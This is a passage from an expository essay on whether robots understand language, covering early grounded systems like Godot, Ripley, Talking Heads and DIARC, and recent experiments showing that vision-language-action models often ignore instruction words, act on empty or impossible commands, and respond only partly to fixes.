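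The formula doesn't specify the number of lights, so the same "every" would have led to nine actions in a kitchen with nine lights. A robot that treats truth conditions as goals, in keeping with the semantics-first view, can work out what to do in a situation its builders never listed. If every reading of a sentence contradicted the information the system already had, it told the person that it hadn't understood.

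The system could reason like this only because Bos and Oka had already encoded the facts it needed, including that no kitchen is a corridor, that objects normally stay where they are when the robot moves, and that "switch on" corresponds to a command for supplying power. They also wrote 26 rules for managing the conversation and adapted the speech recogniser to a list of typical sentences. The behaviours they list for Godot include driving, looking around and following people, but not working a light switch, so the example shows only the reasoning. At museum exhibitions, the robot successfully handled simpler exchanges about places and movements.

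The robot Godot divided its map into regions by itself, but a person had to label region 0 "the office" and region 6 "the rest room". Nothing Godot sensed in the office was connected to the word "office", so if someone had turned the room into a kitchen, Godot would have gone on calling it the office.

### Beliefs that a robot can check

Roy (2005), in *Semiotic Schemas*, argues that a robot which depends on a person's description of a room will fail, because the description never quite matches the room. He thinks programs for handling language fail for the same reason. On his definition, a robot's belief that a particular cup is on the table is grounded if two conditions hold:

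- the cup caused the belief, for example through light reaching the camera;
- the belief supports predictions about what will happen to the cup if the robot acts in certain ways.

Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Roy thinks a causal connection is not enough, but he also requires prediction, whereas they require a function acquired through evolution or training. If the robot closes its gripper where it believes the cup is, it should expect the gripper to touch something. If the gripper touches nothing, the robot has reason to give up the belief.

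Roy calls the structures that hold such beliefs semiotic schemas. They link what the robot senses to what it can do, and include links for attention, categories, inferences and predictions. Words refer to things through these schemas, so "cup" would connect to expectations about how a cup looks and what happens when the robot grips it. This goes further than Harnad's stored image of a horse, because the robot can find out that its expectations were wrong.

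Ripley, a robot arm with cameras and a gripper, was one of the machines on which the theory was based. Roy, Hsiao and Mavridis described it in *Mental Imagery for a Conversational Robot* (2004). Ripley kept a simulation of the table, the objects, its own body and the person it was talking to. Objects stayed in the simulation when they passed out of the camera's view. If a person asked for the blue object "on my left", Ripley could work out how the scene looked from that person's position and reach for the blue object on the left of that view. In later work, Mavridis and Roy also let people add objects by describing them, so if someone said there was a red ball on the left, the robot could represent the ball before seeing it.

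Roy would not call that belief about the ball directly grounded, since it came from a person. He requires a robot to have some beliefs that don't depend on anyone else, as infants do when they learn their first words, but it doesn't have to check everything for itself. The program that learned "dax" in a virtual room would not qualify, because Roy requires contact with the physical world.

Roy distinguishes referential meaning, what words are about, from functional meaning, what people use them to achieve. When a customer tells a waiter "This coffee is cold!", the waiter needs to know which coffee it is and see that the customer wants a hot one. Roy's schemas deal mainly with referential meaning. He calls a precise theory of both kinds "a grand challenge for the cognitive sciences".

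Roy and his colleagues designed most of the schemas' structure by hand and used machine learning only to set some of the values. Ripley therefore showed that words tied to sensing and movement could guide an arm, but not how a robot could acquire those ties without an engineer. Roy expected that learning from data would never be enough unless designers also restricted what the system could learn, though current robots give some reason to doubt this.

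### Robots that invent their words

Luc Steels, who introduced the naming game, also had machines play games of this kind about things they could see. In his Talking Heads experiment, which began in 1999, two cameras on motorised stands faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. Software agents took turns controlling the cameras. They started without words or categories, and had only measurements such as a shape's position and colour. If one agent wanted to draw another's attention to a shape, the exchange went like this:

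1. The speaker looked for something that set the shape apart, such as being in the left half of the scene. If none of its categories did this, it made a finer one.
2. It said the word it most strongly associated with that category, or made one up.
3. The hearer checked what the word meant to it and pointed its camera at the shape that fitted best.
4. If this was the wrong shape, the speaker pointed at the right one, and both agents adjusted their associations.

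Unlike the agents in the simple naming game, these also had to develop the categories that their words expressed. If the leftmost shape was also the only red one, a speaker might mean "left" while the hearer took the word to mean "red". They would communicate successfully until a scene had a red shape on the right. Since the scenes varied, such mismatches tended to show up, which gave the agents a reason to change.

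In *AIBO's First Words* (2001), Steels and Frédéric Kaplan then turned to learning from people, teaching a robot dog words for a few toys by showing it each toy, naming it and correcting its answers. When a program sorted the robot's camera images without human help, its groups did not match the toys. The same ball can look very different from one image to the next, and being told that both images show a ball helps a learner ignore the difference.

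In 2008 Steels published a paper called *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved, So What's Next?* He argued that his robots made their own symbols and connected them to the world without a designer telling them what each word meant. This is the best case for a pragmatics-first robot, since the words got their meaning through use. But the designers had supplied the game, deciding who spoke when, what counted as success, how to point and what the robots could measure. The robots also used words only to single out objects, and Brandom would call such words mere labels. A robot with only such words could learn which mug someone meant, but not whether they wanted it washed.

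### Requests in disguise and orders refused

Matthias Scheutz's group, which did most of its work on this subject at Tufts University, concentrated on what people want when they speak. Its robot architecture, DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), connects separate programs for language, beliefs, planning and movement. In *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (2013), Gordon Briggs and Scheutz combined conventions with reasoning about plans to handle indirect requests such as "Can you reach the mug?", much as a person probably does.

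With this design, the robot matches "Could you bring me the other mug?" to a stored rule: if someone asks whether the robot can do something, and their social roles make a request appropriate, the speaker wants the robot to do it. The robot adds this to its beliefs about the speaker and may adopt bringing the mug as a goal. Reasoning about plans helps the robot interpret answers that don't fit a rule, such as "I'm still cooking" when it has asked someone for help.

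Such a rule would give the wrong result with the technician testing the robot's arm. In *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions* (2015), Tom Williams, Briggs and colleagues attached degrees of confidence to the rules, so the robot could ask what the speaker meant when the evidence didn't clearly favour one reading.

A robot that recognises an order may still have good reason not to carry it out. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, gave it five conditions to check, based on what philosophers after Austin call felicity conditions. These must hold for a speech act to come off properly. In the kitchen they might lead to refusals like these:

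| Condition | What the robot checks | Possible refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | "I don't know how to descale a kettle." |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | "I can't reach the top shelf." |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it now? | "I'm carrying a hot pan." |
| Role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to do it for this person? | "Only Ruth can ask me to unlock the door." |
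| Permissibility | Would it break a rule? | "That could hurt the cat." |

In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands on a table, and a man tells it to walk forward. It replies that it can't, because there is no support ahead. He repeats the order, and it objects that walking forward is unsafe. He promises to catch it, and the robot walks off the edge.

The robot gives the reason that stopped it, and it changes what it does when it learns something new about that reason. This is closer to Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons than anything the parrot does. But the programmers had supplied both the connection between walking, support and harm and the fact that being caught removes the danger. We can't tell from one table and one promise what the robot would do at the top of some stairs, or what it would do if it had reason to doubt the man. It also had no way to hold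 him to his promise if he stepped back.

### A model that talks and a model that moves

Engineers no longer write most of these rules. In a common design, a reasoning model talks with the person and plans the steps, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot's body. In the version of Gemini Robotics that Google DeepMind (2025) released, the reasoning model gives the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step.

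A robot of this kind uses language twice. The woman's "Could you bring me the other mug?" goes to the reasoning model, which has to recognise a request, work out which mug is "the other" and decide what to do first. It might then tell the VLA "pick up the blue mug by the sink". This second instruction is closer to literal because the reasoning model has already handled much of the pragmatics. It contains no "you", "me" or "other" and doesn't phrase a command as a question. If the robot brings the wrong mug, an observer who sees only the mug can't tell whether the reasoning model misunderstood the woman or the VLA reached for the wrong thing after receiving the right instruction.

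*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how two VLAs, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, turn instructions into movement. Each has two parts. A vision-language model turns the camera images and the instruction into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A second network, the action expert, uses those vectors to generate a short stretch of movement.

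The action expert learns from recordings of a robot doing tasks. Let x₁ be a recorded movement and x₀ be random numbers. The training program picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network receives xₜ, t and the vectors o from the images and instruction. It has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction that leads from the random numbers to the recorded movement. Training reduces the squared error

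‖v(xₜ, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where v is the network's prediction. This method is called flow matching. When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to aim for, so the network starts from random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps until t reaches 1.

A real movement consists of many numbers, but this example uses only one. Suppose +0.6 swings the arm to the mug on the right, −0.6 swings it to the mug on the left, and the random starting number is 0.2. After "Pick up the mug on the right", a well-trained network predicts a direction of 0.4. A quarter of the way through, the number is 0.3, and at the end it is 0.6. After "Pick up the mug on the left", the network predicts −0.8, and the number ends at −0.6. The camera image and the starting number are the same in both cases, so the different results are due to the instruction alone.

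A network that ignored the words would do badly if its recordings of this scene were evenly divided between the two mugs, because the random start would decide where the arm went and the network would choose the correct mug half the time. But if every recording of the scene showed the arm going right, the network could reduce its error just as far without using the words, because the error measures only how well a movement matches a recording. Only experiments that change the instruction can show what a particular model has learned to rely on.

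The two models differ in how the action expert accesses the words. Both use attention, an operation in which a network compares vectors and mixes in information from the most relevant ones.

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads images and words | SigLIP, with 400 million adjustable values, and Gemma, with 2.6 billion | Cosmos-Reason2-2B |
| Generates movement | A network with 300 million adjustable values | A network with 32 layers |
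| Route from words to movement | The action expert shares attention with the vision-language model, layer by layer | Separate cross-attention layers draw on the vision-language model's output, with access to the words only at every fourth layer by default |

Any connection these two models make between words and things comes from what the vision-language model learned from pictures and text, and from later training on robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that neither model has a separate part for making that connection. Neither has an entry for "mug" that an engineer could look up, as Bos and Oka could look up "kitchen".

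Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a VLA's words might be about things because training preserves whatever helps the robot succeed. However, flow matching trains the network to resemble a demonstration, regardless of whether the mug ends up in the right place. Success still has an indirect influence, because people mostly record movements that work. Copying might also teach the network something about objects, as it does when a child copies a parent's way of holding a cup, but unlike the network, the child soon finds out what happens when the grip is wrong.

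### Gemini Robotics in 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's models for controlling a whole humanoid body. In one demonstration, someone asks the humanoid robot Apollo 2 to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the right bin. It has to connect "green bin" and "bottom shelf" to the same place, and crouch or reach without being told to.

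For longer jobs, the reasoning model observes the room, works out the steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress. It can handle tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions, and it can retry failed steps. DeepMind also built a test of whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts when a task is impossible and asks for human help when it is unsure. Briggs and Scheutz programmed similar checks one at a time, whereas a trained model has to apply them to cases that nobody listed.

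Parada mentions sealing a ziplock bag among the delicate actions that the VLA can complete, but a demonstration can leave out how often a robot fails. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports, from DeepMind's charts, that the robot succeeded at the ziplock task 40% of the time. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7%. A robot may understand "Screw the bulb in" perfectly well and then drop the bulb, so these failures don't count against its understanding of the words.

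*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29% for the earlier model. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

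The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Apollo 2 robots placing loose metal brackets in the right containers. The reasoning model managed the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time in this proof of concept.

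Training for this job took a few weeks, on top of the models' earlier training. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, as saying that performance then dropped very little when the robots moved to the real production line. 宋 adds that the companies did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long the work took. The number of attempts matters because a robot with a true success rate of 85% could easily succeed in 24 out of 25 attempts but could not succeed in 960 out of 1,000, although both results come to 96%.

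The factory result is good evidence that a robot with this design can do useful work outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that it can understand speech. The order of the parts on the production line determined which bracket came next, so the robot didn't have to work out what a person wanted from an incomplete or indirect remark, which a household robot would often have to do.

### Language models that control the body themselves

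General-purpose models have become good enough that some researchers leave out the VLA. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected the language model GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid and gave it ready-made skills, including walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The model chooses a skill, sees what happened and decides what to do next. It also has a memory of where things are, made up of images the robot captured earlier.

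In a kitchen new to the system, someone says to the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and also asks it to throw out "the bad carton." The medicine is out of sight at first. The robot has to treat a question about its ability as a request, work out that "it" means the medicine, find the medicine in its stored images and walk there. DIARC needed a rule for the first step, and Ripley needed a hand-built simulation to keep track of objects out of view. Here the language model has learned from its training how people ask for things, while the researchers supply the memory and the skills. One such errand shows that this combination can work in an unfamiliar room, but not how often the robot would fetch the wrong item.

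Other tests compare general models with networks trained specifically to control robots. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on four general models tested in RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tasks. They did better than the specialised networks at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at complicated movements such as opening doors and pouring. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the four with 76.28%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%.

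In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it badly. When the researchers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it properly with both hands. A language model would almost certainly mention the handles if asked how to lift a pot. So the model probably had the general knowledge it needed, but didn't apply it to the pot it had recognised.

The same tests show how much the system's performance depends on parts other than the model. With a record of its earlier actions, the system put a block into a box in all four layouts tested. Without the record, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movement.

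Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. For each task, a model practised in five scenes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

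GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for nearly half of its successes. All the models could walk to a goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts in total, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

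The models could write and revise their own programs for controlling the robot, so they depended less on ready-made skills than HomeBody did. Artificial Analysis supplied the simulated body, the practice scenes and a clear goal for each task. The laundry goal was to move everything from the chair into the washing machine, which left little to interpret. Nobody in the scene changed the request, pointed at a shirt or corrected the robot. A robot could therefore do well on these tasks and still be poor at working out what people want. The robot's failure with the laundry also doesn't show that it misunderstood the word "laundry".

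The tasks also differ in how well they test the use of words. The piano melody changed from scene to scene, so a model that ignored which melody it had to play would have failed. In the dishwasher task, the goal was always to put the dish from the table into the rack, so a robot that had learned to do this whenever it saw a dishwasher would have scored just as well without reading the instruction.

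## Tests of whether the instruction decides what the robot does

If a scene allows only one task, a robot can do what someone asked without using the words. People who record training data for robots usually set up a scene, choose a task and repeat it many times. If there is a cabinet in view whenever the instruction is "open the cabinet", and never otherwise, the picture gives the instruction away. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the problem mathematically. Let v be what the camera shows, ℓ the instruction and a the robot's movement. Then

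I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is how uncertain someone would be about the instruction after seeing the picture, measured in bits. The left-hand side is how much of that uncertainty seeing the movement would remove. If four tasks are equally common in the same scene, the right-hand side is 2 bits, and a network can't imitate the recordings well without using the words. If the scene always goes with one task, both sides are zero, and nothing in the recordings trains the network to connect the words to the movement.

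### Succeeding without the words

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions removed and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from a collection called RoboCasa. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with four suites of ten simulated tasks:

| LIBERO suite | Success when trained with instructions | Success when trained without them |
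|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks use the same kitchen layout and objects. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is about what the network without instructions achieved. In the other three suites, each scene has only one task.

So a robot can pass three of the four suites without language, but this doesn't show that a network trained with instructions ignores them. An instruction intervention, which changes the words and keeps the scene fixed, can test that. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement as before. They also changed the scene and kept the words. When they took the bottle of dressing away, the arm still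 reached for its usual place, and when they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup.

These were single demonstrations, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this by replacing instructions with random sentences such as "Please inspect the purple umbrella carefully". In the Object suite, the VLA π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of attempts, down from 98.2%. In the Goal suite, its success fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The instruction therefore made some difference in both suites, but much more in the Goal suite, where the scene left the task open.

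### Instructions that nobody could carry out

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, put one object on a table, such as a ketchup bottle, and told a real robot arm to put either that object or a different one in a bin. If it was told to put the mustard away and there was only ketchup, it should have done nothing. Three VLAs picked up the wrong object, often in more than 75% of attempts.

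The researchers had trained these VLAs further on 2,000 recordings, each with a single object on the table and an instruction naming it. The right response was always to pick up whatever was there, and the robots learned to do that. No recording showed an arm staying still because the named object was missing.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained networks an empty instruction, as a robot might receive if its speech recogniser dropped a sentence. Each network made 200 attempts in the LIBERO Goal kitchen, and none ever stayed still. Five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of attempts, and each completed certain tasks more often than others. π0.5, for instance, most often put the bowl on the plate. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed any task, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 attempts.

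With an empty instruction, π0.5 still completed a task in 94% of attempts, though nobody had requested one. LIBERO's usual scoring would have hidden this, because it counts only whether the robot did the one task assigned to that attempt. By that measure, π0.5 succeeded 9% of the time.

Jang and colleagues also gave impossible instructions, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", to two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. The robots moved every time, and the two versions completed some other task in 61% and 73% of attempts. But the instruction did decide which task they did when it named another one that was possible in the kitchen. They completed the new task in 92% and 96% of attempts, almost exactly as often as they completed the original ones.

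DIARC, the architecture whose robot refused to walk off a table, had separate checks for whether an action was possible and whether it was permitted. These networks have no such checks and learned only from recordings of an arm carrying out a task. Some people who prepare such recordings even delete the moments when the arm is still.

### Scenes with many possible tasks

Following an instruction from training in a familiar kitchen is a fairly weak test, because a network could learn each sentence as a label for one movement. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, designed a test to detect this. They trained nine networks on 75 tasks in six kinds of scene, with several tasks possible in each. Four kinds of scene had 16 tasks, one had seven and one had four. Sixteen equally common tasks leave 4 bits of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty about the task, given the scene, is

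(64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.81 + (4/75) × 2 ≈ 3.78 bits

The figure for LIBERO is 0.88 bits, nearly all of it from the Goal suite.

Guo and colleagues scored intent separately from execution. A robot that reaches for the right block but drops it still gets credit for intent. The table gives intent scores averaged over four groups of tasks: spatial relations, properties of objects, ways of moving, and simple logic such as "if A then do B else do C".

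| What changed since training | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 64% | 15% |
| Objects have swapped places | 56% | 22% | 8% |
| Instruction combines familiar words in a new way | 39% | 22% | 14% |
| Both | 36% | 22% | 12% |

When only the instruction was removed, π0.5's score fell from 92% to 15%, so it clearly depended on the instruction. But it had often not learned what the words mean. The clearest case is π0, an earlier model from the same company, which was tested on instructions about which object is to the left of, to the right of or behind another. Its intent score was 98.2% in the familiar layouts and 0.0% when the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same. It had probably learned to send the arm to a particular place when given a particular sentence.

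The scores for new combinations are relevant to the semanticists' argument from new sentences. A person who understands "push the red cube" and "pick up the blue cube" will also understand "pick up the red cube". π0.5 carried out new combinations of this sort much less often than the sentences it had trained on, although its training had included all the relevant words and movements. Tests in the Goal kitchen couldn't show this, because a robot had already learned every instruction it could carry out there.

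### Asking for the milk and getting the ketchup

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether naming a different object changes what the robot picks up. They used the LIBERO Object suite, which has ten scenes, each with a basket and six groceries. The original instruction for each scene names one of the groceries, as in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The researchers changed only that name, for example from "ketchup" to "milk". The milk was in view and within reach, and the robot had learned to pick up milk in another scene.

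They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, networks that also learn to predict what the camera will see next. They then repeated the experiment with the VLAs on real robots in six scenes. The table shows how often the arm clearly went for each object.

| Where | Network | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
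| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

GR00T N1.7 went on to put the original object in the basket in about 91% of attempts, both in simulation and on the real robot, so the robots' failures were not due to the difficulty of the task. Anyone who tested the model only with the original instructions would have thought it followed them very well.

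In the Goal kitchen, versions of the same GR00T model switched to a newly named task at least 92% of the time. Jang and colleagues mention that Peng Xie and Amr Alanwar found the same contrast with another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, which did the newly named task in 97% of attempts in the Goal suite but ignored a changed instruction in the Object suite. The training data most likely explains the difference. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a network has to use the words to imitate the recordings, whereas in the Object suite it can rely on the picture. These networks can therefore learn to follow instructions, but they do so only where the recordings require it.

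### Reading the word inside the network

A robot that takes the ketchup when asked for milk might have lost the word "milk" somewhere between the instruction and the movement. Jiang and colleagues used probes to find out. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal states while leaving the network itself unchanged. It worked as follows:

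1. They gave the network a picture and an instruction, and recorded the vectors that one of its layers produced for the words of the instruction.
2. They averaged these into a single vector h.
3. For each object c, the probe calculated a score w_c · h + b_c, where the weights w_c and the number b_c came from training the probe on other examples.
4. The object with the highest score was the probe's answer.

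The probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. While the arm was reaching for the ketchup, the network still encoded that the instruction had named milk.

The probe's success is less surprising than it sounds, because the instructions differed only in the name of the object, and the probe read vectors that the network had computed from those words. A probe could succeed even if the network had done little more than preserve the word. Jiang and colleagues point out that their probes don't show whether the network used the information, or whether it had connected "milk" to the carton in the picture. In one of their examples, they changed the instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the network's attention from the words for the object stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked it up.

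The word did have some effect on the part of the network that produces movement. Jiang and colleagues converted half-finished internal states into movements to see what the robot would have done at that stage. Naming another object in the scene changed these movements more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence usually changed them most. They analysed only one run for each network this way, and the size of a change doesn't show whether the arm was moving towards the milk.

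They then compared π0.5 before and after it had trained on LIBERO. Before this training, instructions that named the same object produced similar internal states, even in different scenes. Afterwards, states in the middle layers were similar when the scene was the same, whatever object the instruction named. A probe could still detect the object's name, but the name accounted for less of the variation. This fits the idea that training on scenes with only one task teaches a network to rely on the scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the change caused the failures.

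### Swapping internal states

To find out whether information affects a network's output, researchers can alter the internal state that carries it. Wulff and Cangelosi did this with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 using activation patching. They ran each network twice on the same picture, once with the proper instruction and once with a changed one, and saved its internal states. They then ran it again with the changed instruction, but replaced the state at one layer with the state saved from the proper run. The effect of layer k is

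effect(k) = error with layer k replaced − error with the changed instruction

where the error is the one that flow matching uses in training.

In the earlier example with two mugs, the recorded movement goes to the mug on the right, and the correct direction from the random starting number is 0.4. If the instruction is "left", the network predicts −0.8, and the error is (−0.8 − 0.4)² = 1.44. Suppose that replacing the state at layer 3 changes the prediction to 0.1. The error falls to 0.09, so the effect of layer 3 is 0.09 − 1.44 = −1.35, which means this layer carries much of the difference between "left" and "right". If replacing the state at layer 9 leaves the prediction at −0.8, that layer on its own has no effect in this example.

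Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects by a cheaper method called attribution patching. It uses the slope of the error to predict what a replacement would do. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO tasks and changed the instructions in several ways:

- Reversing a direction, as in changing "the left plate" to "the right plate", had some of the largest effects in both networks.
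- Removing the instruction altogether also had a strong effect.
- Replacing an object's name with that of something absent from the scene had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it mattered about as much as replacing the name with a synonym.

A listener who understood the words would respond very differently to the name of an absent object than to a synonym, since naming an absent object makes the task impossible and a synonym leaves it unchanged. This result helps explain why the robots in the other experiments reached for ketchup when someone asked for mustard. Direction words may matter more because the picture doesn't provide the same information. If two plates are in view, a network has to use "left" or "right" to imitate the recording.

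The findings for GR00T N1.7 are more reliable than those for π0.5. The estimates that needed less computation had a correlation of 0.95 with activation patching in GR00T, but only 0.09 in π0.5, where the two methods also disagreed about whether direction words had a positive or negative effect. Because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original recording, they can show that reversing a direction changed the predicted movement, but not that the arm would have gone to the other plate.

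### Attempts to fix the problem

The easiest remedy to try is telling the robot what to do when it has no task. Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before each instruction, but none of the six networks stayed still. Three completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success on proper instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The networks had never learned to treat a sentence as a condition on whether to act, so the extra words only changed which movement they produced.

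Jang and colleagues had more success with a check outside the network. The robot computes its first movement twice, once with the instruction it received and once with an empty one, and stays still if the two movements are nearly the same. With five of the networks, this check stopped the robot in at least 96% of attempts when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". It wrongly blocked at most 5% of proper instructions. The check worked badly for π0.5, blocking 22% of proper instructions and letting through 34% of the attempts with "xxx".

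They also trained GR00T N1.7 to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or a random string. It then stopped completing tasks on such input, although the arm often drifted. But when an instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot still moved every time and completed some task in 66–70% of attempts. The network had learned to recognize the kinds of input it was trained to ignore, but not to check whether a task was possible.

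Lian and colleagues changed the training itself. Their method, LangForce, estimates how likely a movement is given the picture alone, p(a | v), and how likely it is given the picture and the instruction, π(a | v, ℓ). It then rewards the network for making this quantity large:

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

If there are four vegetables on a table, a reach for the carrot might be 25% likely given the picture alone. If the word "carrot" raises this to 100%, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4, which gives a reward of 2 bits. If the word changes nothing, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. On a real robot trained with four vegetables, LangForce raised success from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts. It also raised success rates from 55.2% to 66.5% on one set of simulated tasks and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. The RoboCasa result is weak evidence that the network makes better use of words,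 because a network could score 44.6% there without being given any words.

Guo and colleagues tried LangForce and three other remedies on RoboFollow: stronger vision-language models, question-answering mixed into the training, and a method that exaggerates the difference an instruction makes to the predicted movement. None of the four closed the gap in performance between familiar and changed instructions or layouts. Lian and colleagues recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible, so that networks have to use the words. The RoboFollow results suggest that this is necessary but not enough, since the networks had trained on such scenes and still did poorly when the objects were moved. More varied data may help further. Guo and colleagues note that π0.7, a later model in the same series as π0.5, follows instructions better after training of that kind, according to its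 developers.

Vo and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to find the named object and the bin. The system hides everything else before the VLA receives the image, so the VLA can go on picking up whatever is in front of it and still pick up the right object. When the named object was missing, the robot correctly did nothing in about 95% of attempts, compared with about 40% at best for π0.5 and 10–15% for the other VLAs. With seven other objects on the table, it succeeded about 80% of the time, while the ordinary VLAs succeeded less than 10% of the time.

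With the extra model, each step took 0.78 seconds, compared with 0.15 for the VLA alone, although the researchers later reduced the delay somewhat. They tested it only on picking things up and putting them in a bin. Still, this was the most effective fix for missing objects, and it worked by giving the robot a component used only to connect the words to things in view.

### How far the results apply

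Most of these networks were trained further on a small set of tasks, often in simulation, before they were tested. Vo and colleagues used eight groceries, and LIBERO has 40 tasks. Comparing π0.5 before and after such training suggests that the training itself weakened the influence of the object's name. The failures show what this kind of training tends to produce, but they don't establish a limit on what VLAs can learn. A company that trained a VLA on thousands of homes, with many different requests in each, might get much better results.

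The results also don't apply directly to robots in which a separate reasoning model talks to the person and instructs the VLA, as in Gemini Robotics. A good reasoning model would probably not pass on an order to eat the cream cheese. But the VLA could still take the ketchup when the reasoning model correctly told it to pick up the milk. Jang and colleagues also cite work by Doguhan Yeke and others in which models that plan a robot's steps accepted instructions that were ambiguous or had false premises.

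Researchers could test such a robot in two ways. They could change what the person says and check whether the reasoning model's instruction to the VLA changes to match. They could also change that instruction directly and check whether the arm reaches for something else. If the robot passed only one of these tests, an engineer would know which part to repair.

### What control by words says about understanding

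If a robot picks up the ketchup whether someone asks for ketchup, milk or butter, it isn't acting on the name of the object. This is strong evidence that it doesn't understand the request in any sense that matters to the person making it. It isn't conclusive, because a listener can understand a request and refuse it, as the student in Clark's interview could have done. But she could still have shown that she understood, for example by explaining why she refused. A VLA produces only movements, so a word that doesn't change those has no effect on what the robot does.

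The probes found "milk" inside the network, which might mean that the network understood the word but failed to act on it. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that depends on whether training gave the internal state the function of carrying information about milk. Training in the Object suite did not, because it rewarded these networks just as much when they relied on the scene instead of the instruction. But the vision-language model inside each VLA had already learned from pictures and text, and its state for "milk" could have acquired such a function then, in which case the word would be about milk even though the robot still brings ketchup.

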